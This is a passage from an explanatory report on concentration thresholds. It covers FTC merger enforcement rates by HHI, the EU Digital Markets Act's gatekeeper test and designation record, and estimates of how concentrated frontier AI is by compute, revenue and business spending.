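| 2,400 or more | 3 of 8 | 15 of 21 (71%) | 879 of 1,016 (87%) |

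For most of this period, the presumption began at an HHI of 1,800 and an increase of 100 points. The FTC acted in 83 percent of the markets above both levels and in 39 percent of the others. But where the merger added between 100 and 199 points, the rate was similar just below and just above 1,800. The FTC acted in 35 percent of the markets below 1,800 and 38 percent of those between 1,800 and 2,399, although the second group contains only 16 markets.

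The industry made a large difference. The FTC (2004) published separate figures for oil markets from 1996 to 2003, and subtracting them from the totals gives a different picture of the rest:

| HHI after the merger | Oil markets, 1996–2003 | All other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,800 | 55 of 95 (58%) | 1 of 45 (2%) |
| 1,800–2,399 | 78 of 100 (78%) | 24 of 74 (32%) |
| 2,400 or more | 75 of 81 (93%) | 822 of 964 (85%) |

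Outside these oil cases, the FTC almost never acted below an HHI of 1,800, and it acted in only about a third of the markets between 1,800 and 2,399. Its practice was closer to the 2,500 threshold the agencies adopted in 2010 than to the 1,800 threshold they had published. The FTC may have had good reason to be stricter with oil companies, because they sell nearly identical products, often at prices their rivals can see, which makes tacit coordination easier.

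The staff made far fewer separate decisions than there are markets in the data, because one merger can involve many local markets. In the edition covering 1996 to 2005, oil and grocery mergers made up 16 percent of the cases but 45 percent of the markets.

These percentages cover only mergers that the agency had already chosen to investigate. The staff also left out investigations that closed before they had a complete record of market structure, which probably included many of the easiest cases to clear. The HHI figures depend on the markets that investigators proposed. An investigator who suspects harm has more reason to look for evidence of a narrow market, where the HHI will usually be higher. A company therefore can't infer from the 87 percent rate how likely the FTC is to act simply because a merger exceeds the threshold.

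### Mergers that escaped close review

Answering that question requires a count of all mergers above the threshold, including those that officials never investigated. Zarek Brot-Goldberg, Zack Cooper and colleagues made such a count for hospitals in *Is There Too Little Antitrust Enforcement in the US Hospital Sector?* (2024). They found more than 1,000 mergers between 2002 and 2020. The FTC's standard screening tools would have flagged about 20 percent of them as likely to lessen competition. The FTC took action against 13, which is fewer than one in 15 of the flagged mergers even if all 13 were among them.

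The flagged mergers between 2010 and 2015 raised prices by more than 5 percent on average, so the screens identified mergers that were harmful on average. Only about half of the flagged mergers were large enough to require a filing. This explains part of the inaction, but the FTC was also notified of many mergers that it didn't challenge.

Limited staff and money help explain why. Shapiro reports that companies filed 3,029 mergers eligible for a second request in the 2022 fiscal year, and the agencies issued 47. They had long issued about 50 a year, which Shapiro attributes to their resources. Filings rose from a previous peak of about 2,100 in 2018 to more than 3,000 in both 2021 and 2022, but second requests did not rise with them, so the share of eligible mergers that received one fell to 1.6 percent, from a usual range of 2.5 to 3.5 percent.

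Most filings don't involve competitors, so the low percentage alone doesn't prove that the agencies missed harmful deals. In 2022 the merging companies had sales in the same broad industry in only 364 of the 3,029 mergers. But even if all 47 second requests had gone to those 364 mergers, they would have covered only about 13 percent of them.

The mergers that reach court usually exceed the thresholds by a wide margin. Between 2010 and 2020, the average litigated merger would have raised the HHI by more than 1,900, to about 5,800. Shapiro also lists 12 cases against mergers between competitors that the Biden administration's agencies filed between November 2021 and January 2024. The alleged figures were mostly far above the 2010 thresholds of 2,500 for the HHI and 200 for its increase. Shapiro infers that those thresholds had not constrained the agencies and expects the lower ones to change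 little in practice. However, nearly all of these cases predate the 2023 guidelines, and litigated cases don't measure how many mergers the thresholds deter.

Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated how large a price increase the agencies tolerate. In their model, officials make an uncertain forecast of a merger's effect on prices, based partly on its concentration figures, and challenge the merger if the forecast exceeds a limit. The agencies behaved as if that limit were between 4.8 and 6.3 percent. In the 2023 version of the paper, which relied on only ten challenged mergers, the estimate was 8 to 9 percent, so the exact figure is uncertain.

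Both versions nevertheless suggest that the agencies could be much stricter while blocking few mergers that lower prices. The main drawback would be the extra work, since reducing the limit from about 8 percent to 5 percent nearly tripled the number of challenges in the 2023 version. If a legislature lowers a threshold without paying for more investigators, the agencies will have more mergers to choose from but little more capacity to act on them.

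Officials can also change how they respond to a threshold without changing its value. In fiscal year 2020, the agencies granted 861 of 1,133 requests from companies to end a merger's waiting period early. They suspended the practice in early 2021, and in fiscal year 2022 they granted five of 1,345 requests.

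## The Digital Markets Act gatekeeper test and its record since 2023

Unlike the American triggers, the gatekeeper test in the EU's Digital Markets Act doesn't depend on a merger. The Commission made its first designations in September 2023 and its latest in December 2026. The record is short, but it shows how often the Commission's decisions have matched the test's numerical thresholds and how long the duties take to apply.

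### Three criteria and the numbers behind them

The Act lists ten kinds of core platform service: online intermediaries such as marketplaces and app stores, search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing, and advertising services run by a company that provides any of the other nine. A service outside the list can't make its owner a gatekeeper, however many people use it.

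In Article 3 the European Union sets three criteria in words, and gives numbers that create a presumption that a company meets each one.

| Criterion | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service offered in at least three member states |
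| An important gateway between businesses and their users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user numbers reached in each of the last three financial years |

A business user is someone who uses the service to supply goods or services to end users. A restaurant with a page on a social network is a business user, and a diner who reads the page is an end user.

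Politicians chose these figures to describe very large companies, without estimating the size at which harm begins. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, said the financial thresholds corresponded roughly to the top half of a European index of 50 leading shares, according to Agence Europe's *DMA designation thresholds and interoperability at heart of provisional agreement*. The 45 million end users are about a tenth of the EU's population. Unlike the American filing thresholds, the financial figures are not adjusted each year, so inflation and rising share prices will bring more companies above them. The Commission can update the method for counting users, but changing the thresholds would take new legislation.

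A company has to meet only one of the two financial thresholds. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was below the €7.5 billion threshold for EU turnover in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but above the €75 billion threshold for global value. ByteDance objected that this value came mainly from its business in China. The Commission answered that the value threshold measures a company's whole financial capacity, including its ability to buy innovative rivals (General Court of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court*, 2024). This threshold could catch a highly valued young company long before it has much European revenue.

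None of the Act's numerical thresholds is a market share, so the Commission doesn't have to define a relevant market. Under the Act's preamble, it should discard arguments about market definition and arguments that a company's conduct is efficient. Meta defeated the FTC in 2025 by arguing that its market included TikTok, but that defence isn't available under the Act. TikTok is itself a gatekeeper service in Europe. This is compatible with Meta's win in the US, because the Act addresses businesses' dependence on a service to reach people, and they may depend on several rival services at once.

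The Commission still has to decide what counts as one service. Apple offers versions of its App Store on several devices, and if the Commission had to count each version separately, the smaller ones could fall below 45 million users. The General Court rejected Apple's challenge on this point in July 2026. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the court treated the versions as a single service because they all connect app developers with users. This dispute is narrower than market definition because it concerns only one company's products, not their possible substitutes. The Act also forbids companies to split a service, by contract or by technical means, to stay under the thresholds, and the Commission can still designate a company that does so.

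### From notification to binding duties

A company measures itself against the thresholds and has two months to notify the Commission once it meets all of them. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate it. If the company doesn't notify and then fails to answer a request for information, the Commission can designate it on the available evidence. The Commission must also check for new gatekeepers at least once a year.

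The company may argue with its notification that it exceeds the numerical thresholds but does not meet the gatekeeper criteria. The Commission can reject the argument within the same 45 days. If the argument manifestly calls the presumption into question, the Commission can open a market investigation, which it should try to finish in five months.

A gatekeeper must comply with the Act's duties for a service within six months after the Commission lists that service in a designation decision. These duties include getting users' consent before combining their personal data from different services, and letting them move their data to a competitor. A gatekeeper that owns an operating system must also give other companies' products access to the system's features.

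A gatekeeper must also tell the Commission about every planned merger with another digital company, even one too small for any merger authority to review. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reports that gatekeepers have filed some "acqui-hires" as a precaution, although they doubted that these deals were mergers. The American filing rules miss such deals, but the gatekeeper's duty depends mainly on who the buyer is. This duty is only to inform the Commission, and it doesn't make the deal wait for approval.

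Designation has no fixed end date. The Commission must review each gatekeeper at least every three years, and a company can ask for an earlier review if the facts have changed substantially. The company's duties continue during the review.

### Designation below the numbers

The Commission can also designate a company that misses one or more thresholds but meets all three criteria. No presumption applies in these cases, so the Commission has to establish each criterion itself. It considers factors such as the company's size, network effects, access to data, and how hard it is for users to switch. It should try to finish the investigation within 12 months.

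Article 17(4) covers a company that isn't yet entrenched but foreseeably will be. The Commission can impose on such a company only those duties from a shorter list that are needed to stop it from becoming entrenched by unfair means. The list includes letting users move their data and opening an operating system to other companies' products. It leaves out the consent rule for combining personal data and the ban on favouring one's own products in rankings.

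This part of the Act is the closest to the American idea of stopping a harmful tendency in its incipiency. The Commission had not used it as of April 2026. The evidence it requires is harder to gather than a user count, because officials have to predict which young company will last. They also have to find that its service belongs to one of the ten listed kinds.

### Which services the Commission designated

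The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists the seven gatekeepers and 23 services that the Act covered in April 2026. The Commission added two cloud services in December.

| Gatekeeper | Designated on the numbers | Designated below the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Google Search, Android, Chrome, YouTube, Google Play, Google Maps, Google Shopping, advertising | |
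| Amazon | Amazon Marketplace, advertising | Amazon Web Services (AWS) |
| Apple | App Store, iOS, Safari | iPadOS |
| Booking | Booking.com | |
| ByteDance | TikTok | |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger, advertising; Facebook Marketplace until April 2025 | |
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Windows | Azure |

Another 12 services met the numbers and escaped designation.

| Service | Kind | Commission's decision |
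|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com | Email | Accepted the rebuttal, September 2023 |
| Samsung Internet | Browser | Accepted the rebuttal, September 2023 |
| iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Messaging, search, browser, advertising | Cleared after investigation, February 2024 |
| TikTok Ads, X Ads | Advertising | Accepted the rebuttal, May 2024 |
| X | Social network | Cleared after investigation, October 2024 |
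| Apple Ads, Apple Maps | Advertising, maps | Accepted the rebuttal, February 2026 |

The Commission has designated 23 services, counting Facebook Marketplace, because they met the numerical thresholds. Another 12 met the thresholds but were not designated because companies rebutted the presumption, so the Commission judged that about a third of the 35 services above the thresholds were not important gateways. The law describes successful rebuttal as exceptional, but 12 of the 15 rebuttals that companies filed succeeded. The standard may still be hard to meet, because companies presumably contest the presumption only where they have a good case, and they did not contest it for the other 20 services.

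The numerical thresholds seem to give wrong results mainly because they are absolute. Bing can have more than 45 million European users and still be tiny compared with Google Search. At the rebuttal stage, the preamble lets the Commission consider a service's importance relative to the overall scale of similar services, without formally defining a market. Email is a different case because the Commission accepted that Gmail and Outlook.com run on open standards, so a business can write to a Gmail user from any email service without Google's permission.

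The test would be a poor basis for automatic penalties because it misjudges a third of the services it catches. It works better for selecting cases, since the companies themselves supplied the evidence and the Commission settled most of the contested cases within a few months. The thresholds also miss some gateways. The Commission has designated three services that fell below them, but nobody knows how many others it hasn't investigated.

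Some gatekeepers and their trade associations complained that the thresholds are arbitrary and may target companies from particular places. Six of the seven gatekeepers have American parent companies and the seventh is Chinese. This is consistent with the complaint, but it could also be because few European companies run consumer platforms of this size.

### How Facebook Marketplace got off the list

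By April 2026, Facebook Marketplace was the only service the Commission had removed from its list of designated services. People use Marketplace mostly to sell things to each other, and private sellers are not business users. In March 2024, days before the duties took effect, Meta asked the Commission to reconsider. Meta had taken steps to limit commercial selling on the service. The Commission found that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024 and removed it in April 2025.

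A company can therefore get a service removed from the list by lowering the number that qualified it. The ban on splitting services doesn't prevent this, since Meta reduced business use of Marketplace without dividing the service. The change probably served the law's purpose, because a service with few business users has few businesses to exploit. The tactic would be more worrying if a company could lower the number while keeping the market power it is meant to indicate.

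A service has to exceed the user thresholds for three years before the durability presumption applies, but a single year below one of them was enough for Marketplace to lose its designation.

### iPadOS and the cloud

Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, was the first service that the Commission designated without all the numerical thresholds being met. The Commission opened an investigation in September 2023 and designated iPadOS in April 2024. iPadOS had about 11 times the required number of business users. It had slightly fewer end users than the required 45 million, but that number was rising. The Commission also found that both groups were locked in. This was a mild use of discretion, because iPadOS would probably have crossed the end-user threshold soon.

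The thresholds are harder to apply to cloud computing, which has been on the Act's list of services from the start. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to other companies, including many AI developers, but none of the major providers notified a cloud service in 2023, and they told the Commission that they didn't meet the thresholds. One reason is how the Act defines users. Someone who books a holiday on a website that runs on AWS is the website's customer and may never deal with Amazon. The thresholds work better for services that connect businesses with consumers, and they can miss a company whose direct customers are nearly all businesses.

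The Commission opened investigations of Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure cloud services in November 2025. Its June press release, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), sets out the case for designating them as gatekeepers even though they miss the thresholds. In the Commission's preliminary view, they were the two largest cloud services in the EU and had far outpaced competitors in capacity and investment, and their customers found switching expensive. It also considered that their AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when customers chose a provider.

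On 8 December 2026 the Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the two companies had held leading positions for nearly two decades, and their proprietary technology made it hard for businesses to leave. They have until June 2027 to comply.

ICLE's *Clouded Judgment*, written after the preliminary findings, argues that the Commission confused being a gatekeeper with being large. The argument has some force, because several of the findings concern turnover, capacity and investment, which would also describe a very successful supplier that doesn't control anyone's access to customers. The findings on switching are more persuasive, because a business that can't move its software without rebuilding much of it needs its provider in order to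 serve its own customers. But a business can depend just as much on its electricity company, so dependence alone may not make a supplier a gateway in the ordinary sense.

The Act's duties may not suit cloud services even if the designation is right, because legislators wrote many of them with app stores, search engines and social networks in mind. A third investigation covers whether the duties deal with cloud problems such as poor interoperability and one-sided contracts. Its report is due by May 2027, a few weeks before the existing duties start to bind AWS and Azure.

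### How strong a rebuttal has to be

In its notification of 3 July 2023, ByteDance argued that TikTok was a video-sharing platform, that it had not met the three-year threshold, and that ByteDance's evidence rebutted the presumptions in any case. The Commission classed TikTok as a social network and found that it met all the thresholds. ByteDance did not dispute either finding in court. TikTok had 125 million end users in the EU in 2022. The Commission rejected the rebuttal without a market investigation and designated ByteDance on 5 September.

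ByteDance sued, arguing that a company should only have to raise doubts about the presumption to get a full investigation. In July 2024 the General Court of the European Union rejected that argument and held that the company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the numbers are misleading. The evidence doesn't have to be numerical, but it must relate directly to the thresholds. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance* (2024), the court also found that the Commission had made some errors in assessing ByteDance's arguments, but that these didn't affect the result.

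This is much stricter than the American approach, which leaves the burden of persuasion on the government. Under the Digital Markets Act, the company must persuade the Commission, which also proposed the law.

ByteDance appealed in September 2024. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small* reports that at the hearing in May 2026, ByteDance's lawyers said the General Court had merged two separate tests. They argued that a company can obtain an investigation with arguments backed by relevant evidence, even if that evidence isn't conclusive. They also complained that a law meant for entrenched companies was catching fast-growing challengers. According to Courthouse News, the Commission replied that TikTok's rapid growth was a reason to apply the law, because it should apply before a platform becomes untouchable.

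In October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi would keep the high standard but make meeting it more useful to companies, because the Commission would then have to open an investigation. The DMA says only that it "may". The opinion doesn't bind the Court, which had not yet ruled when Schrepel wrote.

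Schrepel objects that the "high degree of plausibility" standard does not come from competition law. Of the 1,061 judgments Schrepel searched, only the ByteDance judgment itself contains the phrase. In an ordinary dominance case, the authority bears the burden of proof and the company can introduce new evidence in court. Schrepel accepts that the Act reverses the burden of proof by design. That reversal is easier to defend for a designation, which imposes duties, than it would be for a finding that a company broke the law.

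The other challenges have not changed the list either. In July 2026, the General Court ruled Apple's legal challenges over iMessage inadmissible. Meta has also challenged the Act in court (South China Morning Post, *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech*, 2026). Litigation hasn't postponed the duties. The General Court refused in February 2024 to suspend ByteDance's designation, so TikTok had to comply from March while the case continued.

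### How long the trigger takes

The Act's three-year test and its procedural deadlines can together delay a gatekeeper's duties by nearly four years. Suppose a service first reaches 45 million end users and 10,000 business users in 2024, and its owner is already worth more than €75 billion. If the service stays above both thresholds, it completes its third year at the end of 2026. The owner must notify the Commission by the end of February 2027, the Commission has until about early May to designate it, and the duties bind in early November, 46 months after the start of the first qualifying year. A five-month investigation of a rebuttal would extend the delay to 51 months.

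The procedure takes only about ten of those 46 months and the three-year requirement takes the rest, so officials could do little to shorten the wait by working faster.

Actual cases show how long the procedure takes once it begins.

| Service | Start of the procedure | Designation | Duties bind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Notification, July 2023 | September 2023 | March 2024 | 8 months |
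| iPadOS | Investigation, September 2023 | April 2024 | October 2024 | 14 months |
| AWS and Azure | Investigation, November 2025 | December 2026 | June 2027 | 19 months |

The Act's numerical test works as a precommitment, but it is slow for a new service because it requires three years of user figures. Investigating a service below the thresholds doesn't require those figures and could be faster, but officials must first choose to open the investigation. The cloud providers told the Commission in 2023 that they were below the thresholds, and it took more than two years to open an investigation.

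A binding duty doesn't guarantee prompt compliance. Meta had to meet the consent rule from March 2024. It asked people in the EU to choose between letting it combine their data for advertising and paying for a subscription, and in April 2025 the Commission found that this broke the rule. By then Meta had introduced an alternative with less personalised advertising. After talks with the Commission, it let users choose between sharing all their data for advertising and sharing less from January 2026, 22 months after the duty took effect. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven non-compliance cases. Two had ended in fines, for Apple and Meta, one had closed after Apple made changes, and four were still open.

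### The 2026 review and the cost of compliance

The Act requires the European Commission to review it every three years. In its first review, in April 2026, the Commission concluded that the Act was working and needed no amendment.

Some gatekeepers told the Commission that the Act imposes high costs on them and on others, and a few wanted it abolished or substantially changed. The Commission answered that legislators knew of these costs when they adopted the law, that only a handful of very large companies bear them, and that they should fall as companies design new products to comply from the start. It also argued that separate competition cases or 27 national laws would have cost more. This argument is plausible, but nobody can observe those alternatives, and the Commission was reviewing a law that it had proposed and enforces.

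The evidence of the Act's benefits is early. At some gatekeepers, more than 45 percent of users refuse to let the company combine their data, with refusals reaching 90 percent for some requests. More than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, have built services on the new rights to transfer data. People and businesses are using the choices the Act gives them, but these figures don't measure whether the gatekeepers have become easier to displace.

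### What the review decided about AI

The Act's list of services doesn't name generative AI, which reached the mass market shortly after the Act entered into force. Many respondents urged the European Commission to enforce the existing rules strictly, many others wanted new rules for AI, and a smaller group, including gatekeepers, warned that intervention would be premature in a young and competitive sector.

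The Commission said it would keep monitoring generative AI as a priority and consider whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants, a category the Act already covers, but it did not propose a new category. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests or questions and uses them to give access to other services or control connected devices. A chatbot that only answers questions fits the first half of that definition, while one that also books a hotel or orders a meal through another company's service fits both. By April no company had notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that met the numerical thresholds. ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated under the separate Digital Services Act, was not on the list of gatekeeper services.

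For now, the Act reaches AI mainly through services the Commission has already designated. Microsoft now lets users set the Copilot key on its keyboards to open a competitor's assistant. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give other developers access to Android features and share search data with rival search engines, possibly including chatbots that offer search. An AI developer outside the seven gatekeepers has no duties under these rules and may benefit from them. When Meta barred other AI providers from WhatsApp, the Commission turned to ordinary competition law, which it described as the right tool for new conduct outside the Act's duties.

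Critics who wanted the review to go further argued that this leaves the Act behind the technology. Some asked for a category covering AI models and chatbots, and others for a definition of search engines that explicitly includes AI services. Some would extend the data-sharing duties to chat histories and even to a model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Several thought three years was too long to wait because AI changes so quickly.

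The case for a shorter wait is strong if early leads in AI are hard to reverse, because a company could become entrenched before the presumption applies. But the three-year rule also filters out services whose popularity doesn't last, and even with it, about a third of the services above the thresholds turned out not to be gateways. A one-year rule would probably cover more services that aren't gateways. This would do less damage if the early duties were light, like those in Article 17(4), and the full set of duties applied only after three years.

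The Commission can't add a new kind of service by itself. It would first hold a market investigation, with a report due within 18 months, and then propose an amendment for the Parliament and the Council to adopt. The Commission proposed the original Act in December 2020, and the first duties became binding more than three years later, in March 2024.

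## Measuring how concentrated frontier AI is

The Digital Markets Act uses thresholds based on user numbers and euro amounts instead of market shares, but a rule about concentration in frontier AI would need to measure each company's share of some quantity. Anyone calculating these shares has to combine company filings, leaked figures and estimates. Many of the estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing capacity, revenue and models.

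### Who owns the chips

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips in data centres. Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

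The HHI for ownership of the world's AI chips is between about 1,150 and 1,620, below the American threshold of 1,800. Google's 25 percent contributes 625 points. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is 11.5 percent of the total and adds 132. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together own 34.5 percent. They add 397 if their shares are equal (an HHI of 1,154), or 715 if Microsoft has as much as Google and one of the others has the rest (an HHI of 1,472). The other 29 percent adds almost nothing if the holdings are tiny, and at most 145 (29 × 5) if nobody else has more than 5 percent.

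Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns AI chips by starting from chip sellers' accounts and dividing the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports. The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China, and they count a chip when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches it on. Two chips with the same peak speed may differ in memory and software, so one can be more useful than the other.

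### Who uses them

Ownership of computing capacity is a poor guide to who builds frontier models, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models).

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Share of the five | Share squared |
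|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 10.0% | 101 |

The squared shares add up to an HHI of 2,219. The wide ranges hardly affect this result. If DeepMind moves from the bottom of its range to the top and the others don't change, the HHI stays between about 2,200 and 2,450.

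Five firms can't have an HHI below 2,000, even if they are equal in size, so any list of five exceeds the American threshold whatever their shares. The result therefore depends heavily on the firms left off the list. If the listed firms make up a fraction *r* of the market and have an index of *H* among themselves, they contribute *r*²*H* to the true index. The missing firms add almost nothing if they are all tiny, and at most (1 − *r*)² × 10,000 if they are a single firm.

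By this formula, the HHI falls below 1,800 if small developers outside the list use just over 10 percent of the capacity devoted to frontier AI, or about 680,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese companies owned around a million, and several of them build models that compete with the American ones, so the true HHI is quite possibly below the threshold.

Measuring shares against all AI computing capacity lowers the HHI much further. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The five developers used 38 percent of that, and their shares contribute only about 325 points. Even if every other user were as large as OpenAI, the HHI would be about 1,000. Much of the remaining capacity runs systems that do not compete with frontier models, such as those that choose posts for Instagram. The broad figure is more relevant to whether a new developer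 could find chips to rent than to who leads now.

The estimates also depend on where the data come from. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have directly disclosed several years of its capacity, which it reported as electrical power. Epoch's estimate for Anthropic relies partly on an internal memo from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Capacity is hardest to estimate for DeepMind and Meta's lab because they share chips with their parent companies' other businesses.

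Capacity can also change hands quickly through rental. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire SpaceX data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Counting that capacity as Anthropic's instead of SpaceXAI's in the December figures would raise the HHI for the five by about 140, to 2,359. The deal was a rental, but a merger with the same effect would meet the American presumption's first test.

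### Revenue from models

Anthropic applied to list its shares in October 2026, which made its accounts public. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports about $17 billion more for the third quarter, from an amended filing. OpenAI told investors that it took in $10 billion that quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. These figures differ in quality because auditors sign off the annual accounts in a listing application but usually only review the quarterly ones, while OpenAI's figure was leaked by a person familiar with the matter.

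Anthropic had 63 percent of the two companies' combined revenue and OpenAI had 37 percent, which gives an HHI of 5,336. Google, Microsoft and Meta also earn money from models, but much of it is mixed with revenue from search, cloud contracts and advertising. The table shows how the HHI changes with the revenue share assumed for these and other sellers.

| Other sellers' share of revenue | HHI if they are all tiny | HHI if they are one firm |
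|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3,002 | 3,627 |
| 40% | 1,921 | 3,521 |
| 50% | 1,334 | 3,834 |

The index would fall below 1,800 only if the other sellers were all tiny and together had about 42 percent of the quarter's revenue, or $19.5 billion, which is more than Anthropic earned. Voronoi (2026), using Epoch's data, describes the revenue of the other three companies Epoch tracked in early 2026 as modest. Google's revenue could be large enough to matter, but a large share for Google would keep the index high. The finding that model revenue is concentrated is therefore much more secure than the finding for computing capacity.

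The companies' exact shares are less certain, partly because the two developers have accounted differently for sales made through cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic books the whole price of such a sale as revenue, while OpenAI booked only 20 percent before 2026. If putting Anthropic's revenue on a comparable basis lowered it by a fifth, its share of the two companies' combined revenue would fall from 63 to 58 percent, but the HHI would fall only to about 5,120.

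Revenue comparisons also depend on the period measured. Many reports give annualised revenue, which Epoch AI defines as a recent rate extrapolated over a year. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, or almost $6 billion a month, but its revenue for the quarter was $10 billion. Fast growth in September could explain some of the difference, since sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. Anthropic's quarterly revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, so comparing that with OpenAI's $70 billion would make the two companies look about equal. A rule based on revenue would have to specify the period and the treatment of cloud sales, or companies could choose the figures that suited them.

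### Users and paid usage

OpenAI has more users than Anthropic, but Anthropic earned 70 percent more in the third quarter. OpenAI serves around one billion users, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic has about 40 million small customers, though the two counts are not directly comparable because many people use ChatGPT for free. Sacra, a company that analyses private firms, finds that these small customers bring in only 26 percent of Anthropic's revenue, with the rest coming from some 11,900 large customers that each pay at least $100,000 a year. An analyst quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* called Anthropic's Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

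Calculating an HHI for chatbots would require comparable user numbers for Google, Meta and other providers. A rough test is still possible, because one firm with a share above about 42 percent puts the index above 1,800 by itself. With a billion users, OpenAI exceeds that share unless other chatbots have more than about 1.36 billion accounts between them. They may well have that many, because Google and Meta can put an assistant in front of people who already use their other products. User totals also count someone who tries three chatbots three times, and they give someone who asks one question a month the same weight as someone who works with a chatbot all day.

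Shares of paid usage avoid some of these problems. AlgeriaTech's *A Revenue Gap That Closed Faster Than Anyone Modeled* reports that over a year Anthropic's share of business spending on AI rose from 24 to 40 percent, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 percent. Together the two companies contributed 3,076 points to the HHI at the start of the year and 2,329 at the end. The remaining 33 percent at the end would add 1,089 points if one firm held all of it, and fewer if several firms shared it. The figures come from the investment firm Menlo Ventures and from Ramp, which issues company payment cards. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and the card data cover only Ramp's customers, so an official body would want to collect its own numbers.

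Spending also gives little weight to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that runs one on its own machines pays the developer nothing and appears in nobody's user count. If these models are much cheaper than closed ones, they could do a large part of the world's AI work while accounting for a small share of AI revenue.

### Drawing the market, and grouping the partners

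Each of these measures implies a different market. Two more are worth adding, for chip design and for cloud computing.

A 43 percent share of installed computing power for Nvidia is enough by itself to put the HHI for chip design above 1,800, and Nvidia's share is probably higher. Google's own chips account for about a fifth of the world's computing power, but Epoch AI finds that Nvidia supplied most of what the other four large American owners have.

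A rough calculation for cloud computing leaves out Meta, which has no cloud business, and half of Google's chips, since Google says about half of its capacity goes to its cloud division. The same bounds as before give an HHI between about 960 and 1,760. The calculation still counts chips that Microsoft and Amazon use themselves.

| Market | HHI | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Probably above 1,800 | Estimates |
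| Chip ownership | 1,150–1,620 | Estimates |
| Cloud computing for AI | 960–1,760 | Rough estimates |
| Capacity used by five frontier developers | 2,219 | Estimates, partly from company disclosures |
| All AI computing in use | 325–1,000 | Estimates |
| Model revenue, with a quarter unreported | 3,000–3,630 | A company filing and a leak |
| Business spending on AI | 2,330–3,420 | Private surveys and card data |

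A merger authority would choose among these markets by asking what customers could switch to, and for most buyers that favours a market for models over one for chips. If the worry is that a few companies will control the most capable systems, capacity and revenue are both indirect evidence, and they support different conclusions.

The table also treats investors and their AI partners as separate firms. If Google and Anthropic were counted as one firm, the HHI for the five developers would rise by 1,004 (2 × 25.8 × 19.4, calculated from unrounded shares), to about 3,220. Counting Microsoft and OpenAI as one firm would not change the HHI, because Microsoft's own laboratory isn't among the five. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, so combining investors with their partners would count Google and Amazon as one firm, even though they compete in cloud computing.

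Grouping companies by their computing contracts would be worse, because it would turn five developers that compete intensely into one firm with an HHI of 10,000. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all signed cloud deals with Google, and SpaceX rents capacity to Google and Anthropic. The contracts do create some dependence. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes The Register's observation that much of Anthropic's computing power relies on customers who are also competitors.

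Economists have a modified version of the HHI for partial ownership. When one firm has a right to a fraction of a rival's profits but no control over it, the index rises by that fraction multiplied by the two firms' market shares. If Google had a 15 percent stake of this kind in Anthropic, the HHI for the five would rise by about 75 points instead of 1,004. The size of the effect therefore depends almost entirely on whether the investor has control, which officials would have to determine by reading contracts.

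### Unreleased models and internal use

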